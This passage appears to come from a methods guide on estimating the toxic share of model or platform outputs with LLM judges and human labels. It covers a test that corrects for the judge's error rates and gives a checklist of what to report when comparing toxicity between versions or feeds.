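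Developers sometimes want to know whether a model's share of toxic answers is below a limit, for example before releasing a new version. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this that uses an LLM labeler, which they call a judge. They estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from a small set of human labels and use them to convert the limit on toxic answers into a limit on the judge's flag rate. They then lower the flag-rate limit to allow for chance and for uncertainty in the estimated error rates.

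For a limit of 5% and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the converted limit is 5 + 0.85 × 5 = 9.25%. With 1,000 human labels, 50 of them toxic, and 10,000 answers that only the judge has labelled, the model passes if the judge flags less than about 8.0%, which corresponds to a true rate of 3.5%. A test that used only the 1,000 human labels would pass the model at 3.9%, so the judge makes the test stricter without making it safer. With a limit of 25%, the same judge helps, raising the highest true rate that passes from 22.7% to 23.3%.

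Feng and colleagues' experiments included Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. All the procedures they compared kept the risk of wrongly passing a model close to the intended 5%. The new test usually detected acceptable models less often than versions of prediction-powered inference did, but it has the advantage of showing which of the judge's error rates causes the problem.

The test covers one model at a time. If two versions of a model write differently, the judge's error rates may differ between them, so each version needs its own human labels. Even if both versions pass, toxicity may have changed, since one could be at 1% and the other at 3%.

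### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a measured change:

- The classifier's version, threshold and other settings, including the full prompt for an LLM labeler.
- The TPR and FPR on each side of the comparison, with the number of labels behind them.
- The toxic share on each side and the difference in percentage points, with a 95% interval. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend giving both the corrected and the uncorrected results.
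- How the researcher selected texts for labelling, each text's chance of selection, and whether the number of labels was fixed in advance.
- Who the raters were, how many judged each text, what question they answered, whether they saw the context and how many had to object. If groups of raters may disagree, the study should give a result for each. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a way to do this that directs more of the labelling to groups whose judgements an LLM predicts badly.
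- Every check the researcher ran, including those that the trend failed. If the study tests several trends, the intervals should allow for that, since each has its own chance of being wrong.

The wording should match what the raters judged. For the invented feed study, the researcher could write, "Raters called an estimated 8.0% of posts in the ranked feed toxic, compared with 8.25% in the chronological feed, a difference of −0.25 points (95% interval −2.3 to +1.8)." The result would not support the claim that "the ranking does not amplify toxicity", because the interval includes a rise of nearly two points. If the interval had been entirely above zero, the researcher could have written that the ranked feed contained more posts that these raters considered toxic. A claim that the feed harmed its readers would need evidence from the readers themselves.
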